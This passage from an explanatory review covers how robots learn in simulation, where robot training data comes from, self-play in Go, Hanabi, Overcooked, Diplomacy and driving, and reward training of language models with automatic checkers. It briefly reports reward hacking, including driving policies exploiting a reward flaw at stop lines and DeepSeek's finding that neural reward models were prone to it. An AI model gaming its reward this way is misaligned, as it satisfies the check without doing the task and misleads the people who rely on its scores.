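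Legged robots have learned to walk this way for years. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that this works because a walking robot touches little except the floor, and only with its feet. Engineers can cover most of the variation by randomising a few properties, such as the robot's mass and the shape of the ground. The reward is also easy to write, because walking well means moving at the requested speed without falling over. Small errors seldom matter, since a foot can land a centimetre to one side and still hold the robot up.

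Robot hands have much less room for error. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Even a simulation that looks perfect can get the physics slightly wrong. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) writes that a simulator would have to accurately model contacts that shift along edges and surfaces, slight deformations of the material, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. The hands add other difficulties, including play between gear teeth (backlash) and motors that lose power as they heat up.

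Another difficulty is the variety of objects and goals. Floors are much alike, but a kitchen contains noodles, garlic, oily pans and cardboard boxes, and people want something different done with each.

### VIRAL: one task, learned thoroughly

VIRAL's robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, walks to one of two tables, puts down the object it is holding, picks up another, turns round and walks to the other table. Xue and colleagues divided this cycle into five stages, treating the approach to the table and the movement of the hand into position for placing as separate stages. They wrote rewards for each stage, and the main ones are listed below.

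| Part of the task | Reward | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | $e^{-4(d-0.45)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the next object | Stopping 45 cm away |
| Placing | $-F$ within 30 cm of the tray, where $F$ is the force between fingers and object | Letting go |
| Grasping | $\min(h, 0.15)$, where $h$ is the object's height above the table in metres, plus a term for nearing a target point | Lifting the object by 15 cm |
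| Turning | Minus the angle between the robot's heading and the desired one | Facing the other table |

The walking reward is about 0.02 at a distance of 1.45 metres, 0.37 at 0.95 metres and 1 at 0.45 metres, so every step in the right direction increases the reward. The full list has 36 reward terms, including penalties for jerky movement, for tilting the object and for sliding it along the table. Their weights range from three millionths to 10,000. This required no labels, but a great deal of human design. The robot also did not have to learn balance, because its policy sent commands to a ready-made controller that controlled the legs.

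Even with these rewards, the teacher succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts. A robot that has never grasped anything never reaches the point where the grasping reward could guide it, so the team had people steer the simulated robot through the task by remote control and recorded 200 demonstrations. Each practice attempt then began from a randomly chosen moment in one of them, perhaps with the hand already around the object. The teacher used the demonstrations only as starting points and did not learn by copying the operators' movements. Its success rate rose to nearly 95%.

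A program can sometimes find these starting points itself, as in DoorMan's training. Whenever a simulated robot reached a new stage, such as grasping the handle, the program saved a snapshot from which later attempts could start. This required no demonstrations, although engineers still had to define the stages. It is unknown whether this would have worked for VIRAL's task.

The student policy then ran on the real robot with no further training. It completed 54 of 59 consecutive cycles (92%), at 20.2 seconds each. Xue and colleagues compared it with people who operated the same robot remotely through the same balance controller. An expert with more than 1,000 hours of practice succeeded every time and took 21.4 seconds. A novice with about an hour of practice succeeded 73% of the time and was much slower. DoorMan produced a similar result, with 83% success against 80% for experts and 60%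 for non-experts. These comparisons partly measure how awkward remote control is, since any of the operators could easily have moved the objects or opened the doors by hand.

The robot also coped with changes in lighting, tablecloth, table type and starting position. But every practice scene had two tables of nearly the same height (the range was under 3 centimetres), and the policy can do only this one task.

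Xue and colleagues think that simulation will remain useful for safe testing and for skills with a limited range of situations, but is unlikely to produce a general-purpose household robot in the near future. In their view, simulators can already model scooping rice or cutting garlic, but each case needs its own careful tuning, and doing this for the full variety of everyday materials may be more work than collecting real data. Someone also has to build a virtual setting for every chore, and write and adjust the rewards for each task. Nobody can simulate a complication they haven't thought of, such as a pet getting in the way, and real hands are less precise than simulated ones. The researchers write that, for a specific task, a few days of good remote-control demonstrations can often beat months of simulation engineering, because the demonstrator shows what counts as doing the task well.

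### FetchMan: one reward for 150,000 scenes

FetchMan addresses two of these problems, the narrow range of scenes and the long list of rewards. Its robot, also a Unitree G1, has to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. The robot practices in about 150,000 different indoor spaces generated by a program.

Rayyan and colleagues began with imitation learning, but used a script instead of human demonstrators. The script reads the bowl's exact position from the simulator, plans a path to it, then follows fixed phases: reach, descend, close the gripper, lift. Generating 150,000 successful demonstrations, or about 650 hours of robot movement, took about 40 hours on one graphics processor. They then trained a policy to predict the script's actions from camera images and joint readings.

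The policy succeeded in 40% of simulated tests with 5,000 demonstrations and 67% with 50,000, but it stayed at 67% with 150,000. The researchers attribute this plateau to the script's internal record of its current phase, which the policy does not receive as input. The script may be walking in one image and reaching in a nearly identical one. The policy has to guess the phase, and it often reached for the bowl from too far away. More demonstrations from the same script do not help, because they don't reveal the record either. DAgger would not help, since the script's corrections depend on the same record.

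The team got past this limit by letting the policy practise with a single reward, 1 for lifting the bowl and 0 for anything else. The simulator started eight attempts from the same state, and training favoured those that did better than the group's average, a method borrowed from language-model training. Success in simulation rose from 67% to 83%. When the robot started within reach of the bowl, success rose only from 75% to 79%, so most of the gain came from the switch between walking and grasping, where the imitation had gone wrong.

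On the real robot, in rooms new to it, success rose from 17 of 30 attempts (56.7%) to 22 of 30 (73.3%). A difference of five attempts could partly be luck, but it is consistent with the larger test in simulation. The policy itself was trained without real-world data, but its image encoder, DINOv3, had already been trained on real photographs. The choice of encoder was decisive. With SigLIP instead, the imitation policy still succeeded in 42% of attempts in simulation but failed every full attempt on the real robot.

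The simple reward also depends on a good starting policy. When the team applied it to the policy trained on only 5,000 demonstrations, success stayed around 40% and never exceeded 42%. Rayyan and colleagues suggest that too many groups of eight attempts failed completely, which left no successes to compare with the failures. If every scene were equally hard and each attempt had a 40% chance of success, all eight would fail less than 2% of the time, too rarely to fully explain the result. The explanation would make more sense if the weaker policy almost always failed in some scenes and usually succeeded in others.

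A version that fetches any object a user names succeeded 62% of the time in simulation, up from 40% before the practice stage. It also worked on the real robot for several kinds of object, though less reliably than the bowl policy.

### SimToolReal: one goal for many tools

Another way to avoid writing a reward for each task is to find a goal that many tasks share. *SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026) treats tool use as moving the tool through a sequence of poses (positions and orientations). To hammer a nail, for example, a robot has to lift the hammer, turn it, hold it above the nail and swing.

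They trained a robot arm with a five-fingered hand on simulated tools, each with a random handle and a random head. The policy had to bring each tool to one random pose after another. Once the hand held the tool, the main reward was

$$r_{\text{goal}} = \max(d^* - d,\, 0) + B \cdot \mathbb{1}[d < \epsilon],$$

where $d$ is the tool's current distance from the goal, $d^*$ is the smallest distance so far, and $B$ is a bonus for coming within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Suppose a hammer starts 30 centimetres from its goal. Moving it to 20 centimetres earns a reward, but pulling it back to 25 and returning to 20 earns nothing, so the policy cannot collect points by waving the hammer about.

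To give the robot a real task, a person films themselves doing it once. Vision software extracts the tool's poses from the video, and the robot works through them in order. The demonstration therefore serves as an instruction, not as training data. The team tested the policy in 120 attempts covering 24 tasks and 12 real tools it had never practised with. It did best with whiteboard erasers and worst with screwdrivers, which the robot had to turn in its fingers and then keep spinning. In simulation, the policy matched policies that the team had trained for a single tool and task.

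The score in these tests was the share of poses reached, to within 2 centimetres in the real-world trials. A robot could score well without driving in the nail, and Kedia and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee a finished job, particularly where the job takes force. The method also assumes rigid tools, which rules out scissors. The most common cause of failure was the vision software losing track of the tool, which happened in 44% of failed attempts.

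### Where the missing data could come from

The main alternative to simulation is to have people show robots what to do. In teleoperation, a person moves a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and every joint's position. A policy then learns to predict the person's next action from the images, a method called behavioural cloning. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that such data fits the robot closely because it comes from the same machine. But every hour of recording ties up a robot and an operator, who usually can't feel what the robot is touching, and as far as Potter knows, only a fraction of the recordings are good enough to use.

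Goldberg has estimated the shortage of robot training data by converting the text and images used to train a large model into the time a person would need to read or view them, which is about 100,000 years. A rough check for text alone gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. The largest teleoperation dataset that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data, and teams had collected it in less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as ChatGPT was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

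Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long, but doubts that the popular remedies will be enough. Teleoperation is slow, and simulation is unreliable for handling objects. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot recover exact finger movements from it. Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now, using conventional engineering where learning falls short, and saving the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years of sorting parcels. This was far more than the largest teleoperation dataset of the time contained, but nearly all of the data concerns parcels.

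One objection is that the 100,000-year estimate assumes a fixed rate of collection. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a reply to Goldberg on a robotics blog, argues for combining larger fleets of robots with simulation and other sources. The arithmetic partly supports this, since 10,000 robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. Other researchers question whether data alone will be enough, and they debated this at a robotics conference in May 2025. *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, an article by MIT CSAIL, reports the view that the field will probably need both data and hand-built models.

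Since then, the fastest growth has been in recordings of people working without a robot. In *HuMI*, Nai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave people handheld grippers with cameras, plus trackers for the waist and feet, and collected demonstrations three times as fast as by teleoperation. The resulting policies succeeded 70% of the time in unfamiliar surroundings. The demonstrators watched a live preview of how the robot's body would follow theirs, so they could avoid movements the robot could not make. In one task, picking a toy off the floor while kneeling, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts when demonstrators had the preview and in 1 of 10 when they did not.

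Companies have applied the same idea at a much larger scale. Xiaomi (2026) trained a robot model on 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, then on a smaller set that included 7,200 hours from its own robots. An AI model described what happens in the gripper recordings, because there were too many to label by hand. NVIDIA found that training its GR00T N1.7 model on 20,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint, instead of 1,000, more than doubled the average share of a task that the robot completed.

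Its successor, GR00T 2, came out in November 2026. NVIDIA trained it on about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (易, 2026). GR00T 2 learns to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. Human video contains no motor commands, but it can teach the model to predict changes in the scene. In a controlled comparison on 72 real tasks, more human video raised average progress from 50% to 70%. On 50 tasks that were new to the robot, it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% of the time after five for each task, which took less than three minutes to record.

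O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA's full collection of human recordings is larger still, at a million hours, and that the company has released a tenth of it. A million hours is about 114 years, which is roughly a hundred times the dataset Goldberg started from and about a thousandth of 100,000 years. The recordings also differ somewhat from the data Goldberg had in mind, because they track people's heads and hands but contain no information about touch or about the forces in a robot's joints.

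Still, the GR00T 2 results suggest that 100,000 years may be the wrong target, because a robot that can learn how objects behave from video of people does not have to learn everything from robot data. Some of what it needs may also come from ordinary language models. The Huxiu article reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the RoboLab-120 robot benchmark, although it took more than 18 seconds to compute each response. The fast version of GR00T 2 predicts an action in about an eighth of a second.

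Simulation is improving too. In *Practice Makes Precise*, written for NVIDIA, Docca (2026) reports that researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. These tasks are demanding, but unlike most housework, each has a definite end state that a program can check. For skills that are harder to specify, the best results so far come from human demonstrations. GR00T 2 needed very few demonstrations for each new task, but only after training on hundreds of thousands of hours of other people's work.

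## Self-play in games, and why it can fail with human partners

A physics simulator only approximates what a real robot will run into, but a program with the rules of a board game such as Go can compute the exact position after every move and the exact result at the end. A policy that practises on it therefore faces no sim-to-real gap. The policy still needs an opponent, and in self-play the opponent is a copy of the policy. Both sides improve together, so the games don't become too easy.

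### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

The AlphaGo program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to predict the moves in human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. For any position, its network outputs a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result, between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). DeepMind, which built both programs, trained the network in a loop.

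1. Before each move, the program searches ahead through 1,600 possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, and it uses $v$ to judge the position where each continuation stops.
2. It plays one of the moves that the search tried most, and records the share of the search $\pi(a)$ that went to each move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
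4. Training moves $p$ towards $\pi$ and $v$ towards $z$. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the loss is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a).$$

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search finds a strong reply to A and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 continuations on B. The label for B is therefore 75%, and after the network trains on it, the next search starts from a better guess. The result $z$ provides a check on the network's own estimates because it comes from the rules of the game.

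After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days, according to DeepMind (2017), it had also overtaken AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had started from human games and had beaten the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo Zero won its match against Master by 89 games to 11. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games alone. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played worse.

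DeepMind then used almost the same loop for chess and shogi in AlphaZero, which beat the leading programs for both games. Later systems applied this kind of search to mathematical proofs.

### Why any opponent will do in a zero-sum game

AlphaGo Zero had never met a human player in training, yet this did not matter. The reason is that Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by switching alone. If $u(\pi, \sigma)$ is the average score of strategy $\pi$ against strategy $\sigma$, an equilibrium strategy $\pi^*$ satisfies

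$$u(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge w \quad \text{for every } \sigma,$$

where $w$ is a fixed number, the value of the game. In a balanced game $w$ is zero, so a player with an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, this wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws a third, and every other opponent fares the same. Some zero-sum games have several equilibria, but this does no harm, because each equilibrium strategy guarantees the same $w$.

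Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. In practice, training reaches only an approximate solution. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), they trained an agent called DORA on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy without human data. In 26 games against top human players, DORA scored 78% on average after a correction for luck. But when the team trained other agents specifically to exploit DORA, the best of them won 90.5% of its games against DORA, which was therefore still far from an equilibrium.

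### Why the guarantee ends with cooperation

People make mistakes, and in a two-player zero-sum game an opponent's mistake can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to show how this changes when players share a score. In the competitive example, an AI player expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 if the opponent errs. In the cooperative example, it chooses the move that leads to 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but the partner errs and both get 1, the worst result available.

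A partner can also spoil the result without making a mistake, by following a different convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition, in which a convention is a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one solution. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver can keep left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise, each scores 0.

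| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | 0 |
| Keep right | 0 | 1 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both drivers keep left and one where both keep right. If a policy keeps left with probability $q$, two copies of it score $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ on average. This is 0.5 at $q = 0.5$, 0.5002 at $q = 0.51$, and rises to 1 at $q = 1$. A policy that starts slightly above 0.5 will therefore learn to keep left every time, and one that starts slightly below will learn to keep right, each with a perfect score against its own copy. On a British road, the policy that keeps left scores 1 and the one that keeps right scores 0. More self-play cannot help the policy that keeps right, because its training score is already perfect and nothing in the rules or the score indicates that the British drive on the left.

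Language is an extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents learning to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to serve as many soups as they can. To make each soup, they put three onions in a pot and wait for it to cook. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a model that imitates human players, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to cook with this model. They compared this agent with one trained by self-play and one trained with a population of other AI agents.

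Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about matched the better of its rivals in the other two. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant ($p = 0.01$), though smaller than in simulated tests, probably because real people learned to work around their partner's habits. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and stood waiting there while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it played as if everyone would walk round in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

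The human model also behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it may have helped only by preparing the agent for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because training with a population of agents should have had the same benefit and did not, but they don't rule it out.

### Hanabi, and conventions without human data

In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. They share a score of up to 25 and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with the same self-play method, varying only the random starting point and the network's design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. One agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card",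 and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports the same kind of clash among 30 runs of a classical equilibrium-finding algorithm on a tiny version of Hanabi, so neural networks are not the cause.

Other-Play, a method developed by Hu and colleagues, is a partial remedy that needs no human data. In a simple example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of the first nine levers scores 1 point, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. Since nothing distinguishes the first nine, strangers who choose among them match one time in nine and average 0.11 points, so the tenth is the sensible choice. Ordinary self-play never settles on it, because two copies can agree on a lever that scores 1. Other-Play randomly relabels what one partner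 sees during training, for example by swapping the colours of the cards, so that conventions that depend on arbitrary labels fail during training.

Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The improvement was large, but the score with people was still well below what Other-Play agents score among themselves. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of human–AI play in Hanabi, concludes from earlier research that scores between AI agents need not predict how well they will cooperate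 with people.

Other-Play also works only when the problem has a solution that stands out, like the tenth lever. On the narrow road, left and right are mirror images. With random relabelling, every policy would score 0.5, so the method could not determine which side the British use.

Another approach is to train an agent with partners that follow many different conventions, in the hope that people will resemble some of them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained this way, called CoMeDi. In a test with 25 people, each played in Overcooked's ring-shaped kitchen with CoMeDi and three other agents. CoMeDi was the only agent with which they scored higher than with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant ($p = 0.045$). But training with partners that reach the top score in different ways does not prepare an agent for people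 who want something else. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup. The agent has trained with partners that make the most valuable soup in different ways, but with none that simply prefer tomatoes. It adds onions, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

### Diplomacy and the human-regularised rule

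In full Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. They can rarely advance without help. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they have to infer each other's plans from the moves. The game is zero-sum, but self-play's theoretical guarantee covers only zero-sum games with two players. Self-play has still produced excellent agents for six-player poker, where players have little need to cooperate.

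Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA on the seven-player game, again without human data, and it became very strong among its own copies. An equal share of the score is one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games, scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. But a single DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots, also less than an equal share. When the team trained a second DORA from a different random start, each version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other.

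For their next agent, Diplodocus, the researchers kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. They first trained a network to imitate human games. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that this network gives to action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the average value of that action in self-play. Each player maximises its value minus a penalty, $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, for departing from human play. Leaving out a term that fades as the calculation proceeds, the solution is

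$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose that in some position people support an ally 90% of the time and make a surprise attack the other 10%, and that the support is worth 0.5 and the attack 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are $0.9 \times e^5 \approx 133.6$ for the support and $0.1 \times e^6 \approx 40.3$ for the attack, so the attack gets $40.3 / 173.9 \approx 23\%$ of the total weight. Other values of $\lambda$ give a very different balance.

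| $\lambda$ | Support | Surprise attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

If people never chose some third action, its probability would stay at zero, even if two copies of the agent could use it brilliantly.

Diplodocus models the other players with a range of $\lambda$ values, many large enough to keep play close to human habits. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with a $\lambda$ of only 0.0001. It therefore uses the human games mainly to predict what the others will do, and chooses its own moves almost entirely by how well they score in response.

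Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. The people knew that one player was an AI agent, but not which one. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%, about an equal share of the score among seven players. This was far below the superhuman level it had reached in the two-player game.

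### Self-play on the road

Driving looks like a counterexample. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a single policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic in a system called Gigaflow, without any human driving data. The policy controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. On each of three public benchmarks, it beat the best earlier systems, which were specialised for that benchmark.

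But the reward contained many human decisions. It rewarded reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, and it penalised running red lights or stop signs and harsh or jerky acceleration. Many driving conventions are already written into law or painted on the road, so engineers can copy them into a reward. The lane-alignment term alone settles which side to drive on. Each simulated driver also had its own random weights for these terms, so most obeyed the lights, some ran them and a few drove against the traffic. This is domain randomisation applied to drivers, and it may make a real driver resemble one of the variations already met in training.

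None of the tests involved live people. Two of the benchmarks used scenes from recorded traffic, but the other cars followed a formula for keeping a safe distance. In a separate test, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but the surrounding cars were copies of itself. The Hanabi results show that a score achieved with copies can be a poor guide to performance with other partners.

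Follow-up work suggests that the details of the reward matter a great deal. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on Gigaflow's ideas to train policies for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, but fell short of Gigaflow's benchmark results. The policies ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that even after 100 billion steps of self-play, there was still a gap between how well policies drove among copies of themselves and among other kinds of traffic. It credits Gigaflow's success to its randomised reward weights. Some teams still train without demonstrations. *SHRED* (2026), for example, gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards, which requires more human design.

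Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured what recordings of human drivers add to self-play. They reduced the reward to 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. As with Diplodocus, they trained a network to imitate human drivers and penalised the self-play policy for departing from it. They trained each policy for the equivalent of about 63 years and tested it among replayed recordings of human traffic.

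| Training | Human driving data | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play tied to human driving | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play tied to human driving | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play tied to human driving | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% |

The replayed cars could not react to the policy, so this did not test it with live drivers. The 30 minutes of human data do not include all the human input, because the practice scenes also took their starting positions and destinations from real recordings. The policy left the road in 1.4% of scenes with the human data, compared with 0.6% without it.

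Even so, the change in behaviour was clear. Self-play alone produced fast, aggressive driving through narrow gaps, while the policies tied to human data kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions. The roads and the reward were the same for both, so the difference must have come from the recordings of human driving. The self-play policy had not learned how much room human drivers expect, even after 63 years of practice among copies of itself.

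## Automatic checking of mathematics and code

Fixed rules determine whether a proof is valid, as they determine who wins a game of Go, and a program can apply them. A program can also check software by running it and testing whether the outputs are right. AI companies use such checkers to train language models. The model attempts a problem, the checker marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were the first models trained successfully with it, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

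### Three kinds of checker

Answer matching is the simplest automatic check. For example, a model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a typeset box that a program can easily find. The checker compares the boxed number with the stored answer, 77. It has to recognise that 8/5 and 1.6 are the same number, but it ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets full marks. Such guesses seem to be fairly rare. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual check of solutions to 25 school-level problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution was properly reasoned.

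Software tests run the model's program on inputs with known outputs. In Lambert's example, a function for the Fibonacci numbers must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is 1 if every test passes, though some teams give partial credit. Any program that passes is acceptable, however it works. Lambert's team dropped its planned name for the method, "RL with ground truth rewards", because there may be no single right solution to compare with.

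A proof checker is much stricter. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, so guessing the conclusion earns no reward.

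### One training step

A checker produces only a verdict, and training needs to turn it into a change in the model. The usual rule is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for R1 and describes it in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model attempts the same problem $G$ times, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, here 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Its advantage is

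$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the $G$ attempts and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Rare results get more weight, whether they are successes or failures.

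| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing.

Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Let $\rho_i$ be the new probability of attempt $i$ divided by its old probability. Leaving out a small penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, training maximises the average of

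$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big).$$

The clip function limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no further benefit once a correct attempt has become 1.2 times as likely as before, or a wrong one 0.8 times as likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a solution that reaches the right answer is rewarded along with the rest. Over many attempts this mostly averages out, because mistaken steps lead to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

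### What a usable checker needs

For this procedure to work, each check has to be quick, because training requires so many of them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. A person marking one a minute without a break would need about ten years.

The model also has to succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 8% of the time. At 0.1%, this falls to 0.8%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. This may also be why the FetchMan robot's simple reward failed with a weak starting policy.

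Training also requires enough problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems, making 20 passes through the set. After the fifth pass, the model's success rate on these problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but its success rate on new problems stayed at around 72%.

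Lastly, the check has to measure what the engineers want and be hard to fool, because training reinforces whatever scores well. DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that neural reward models were prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

### How well the verifier's law holds up

Wei makes a similar point with the "verifier's law", that a task is easy to train for in proportion to how easy it is to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are, not just marked pass or fail.

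Automatic checking suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1, because a program can immediately measure any proposed arrangement. Google's AlphaEvolve made progress on problems of this kind by proposing and testing a huge number of solutions. It doesn't suit a question such as whether a new diet improves people's health, because anyone can propose a diet in a second but testing it would take years.

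Other cases show that the difference in difficulty between solving a task and checking the answer, which Wei calls the asymmetry of verification, matters less than how easy the answer is to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, but addition would still make a good training task because a computer can do either instantly. An easy check is not enough on its own, though. A guess at a safe's twelve-digit code can be checked at once, but a wrong guess gives no hint about what to try next, so training has nothing to reinforce.

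The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of it, so by July 2025 Lean could have checked any formal proof. None was submitted until November 2026, when provers had become good enough to produce one.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which have the first four properties. But Wei notes that a benchmark without these properties would have trouble becoming popular, so popular benchmarks are a biased sample of tasks. Wei adds that people can make a task verifiable by doing work in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

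### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

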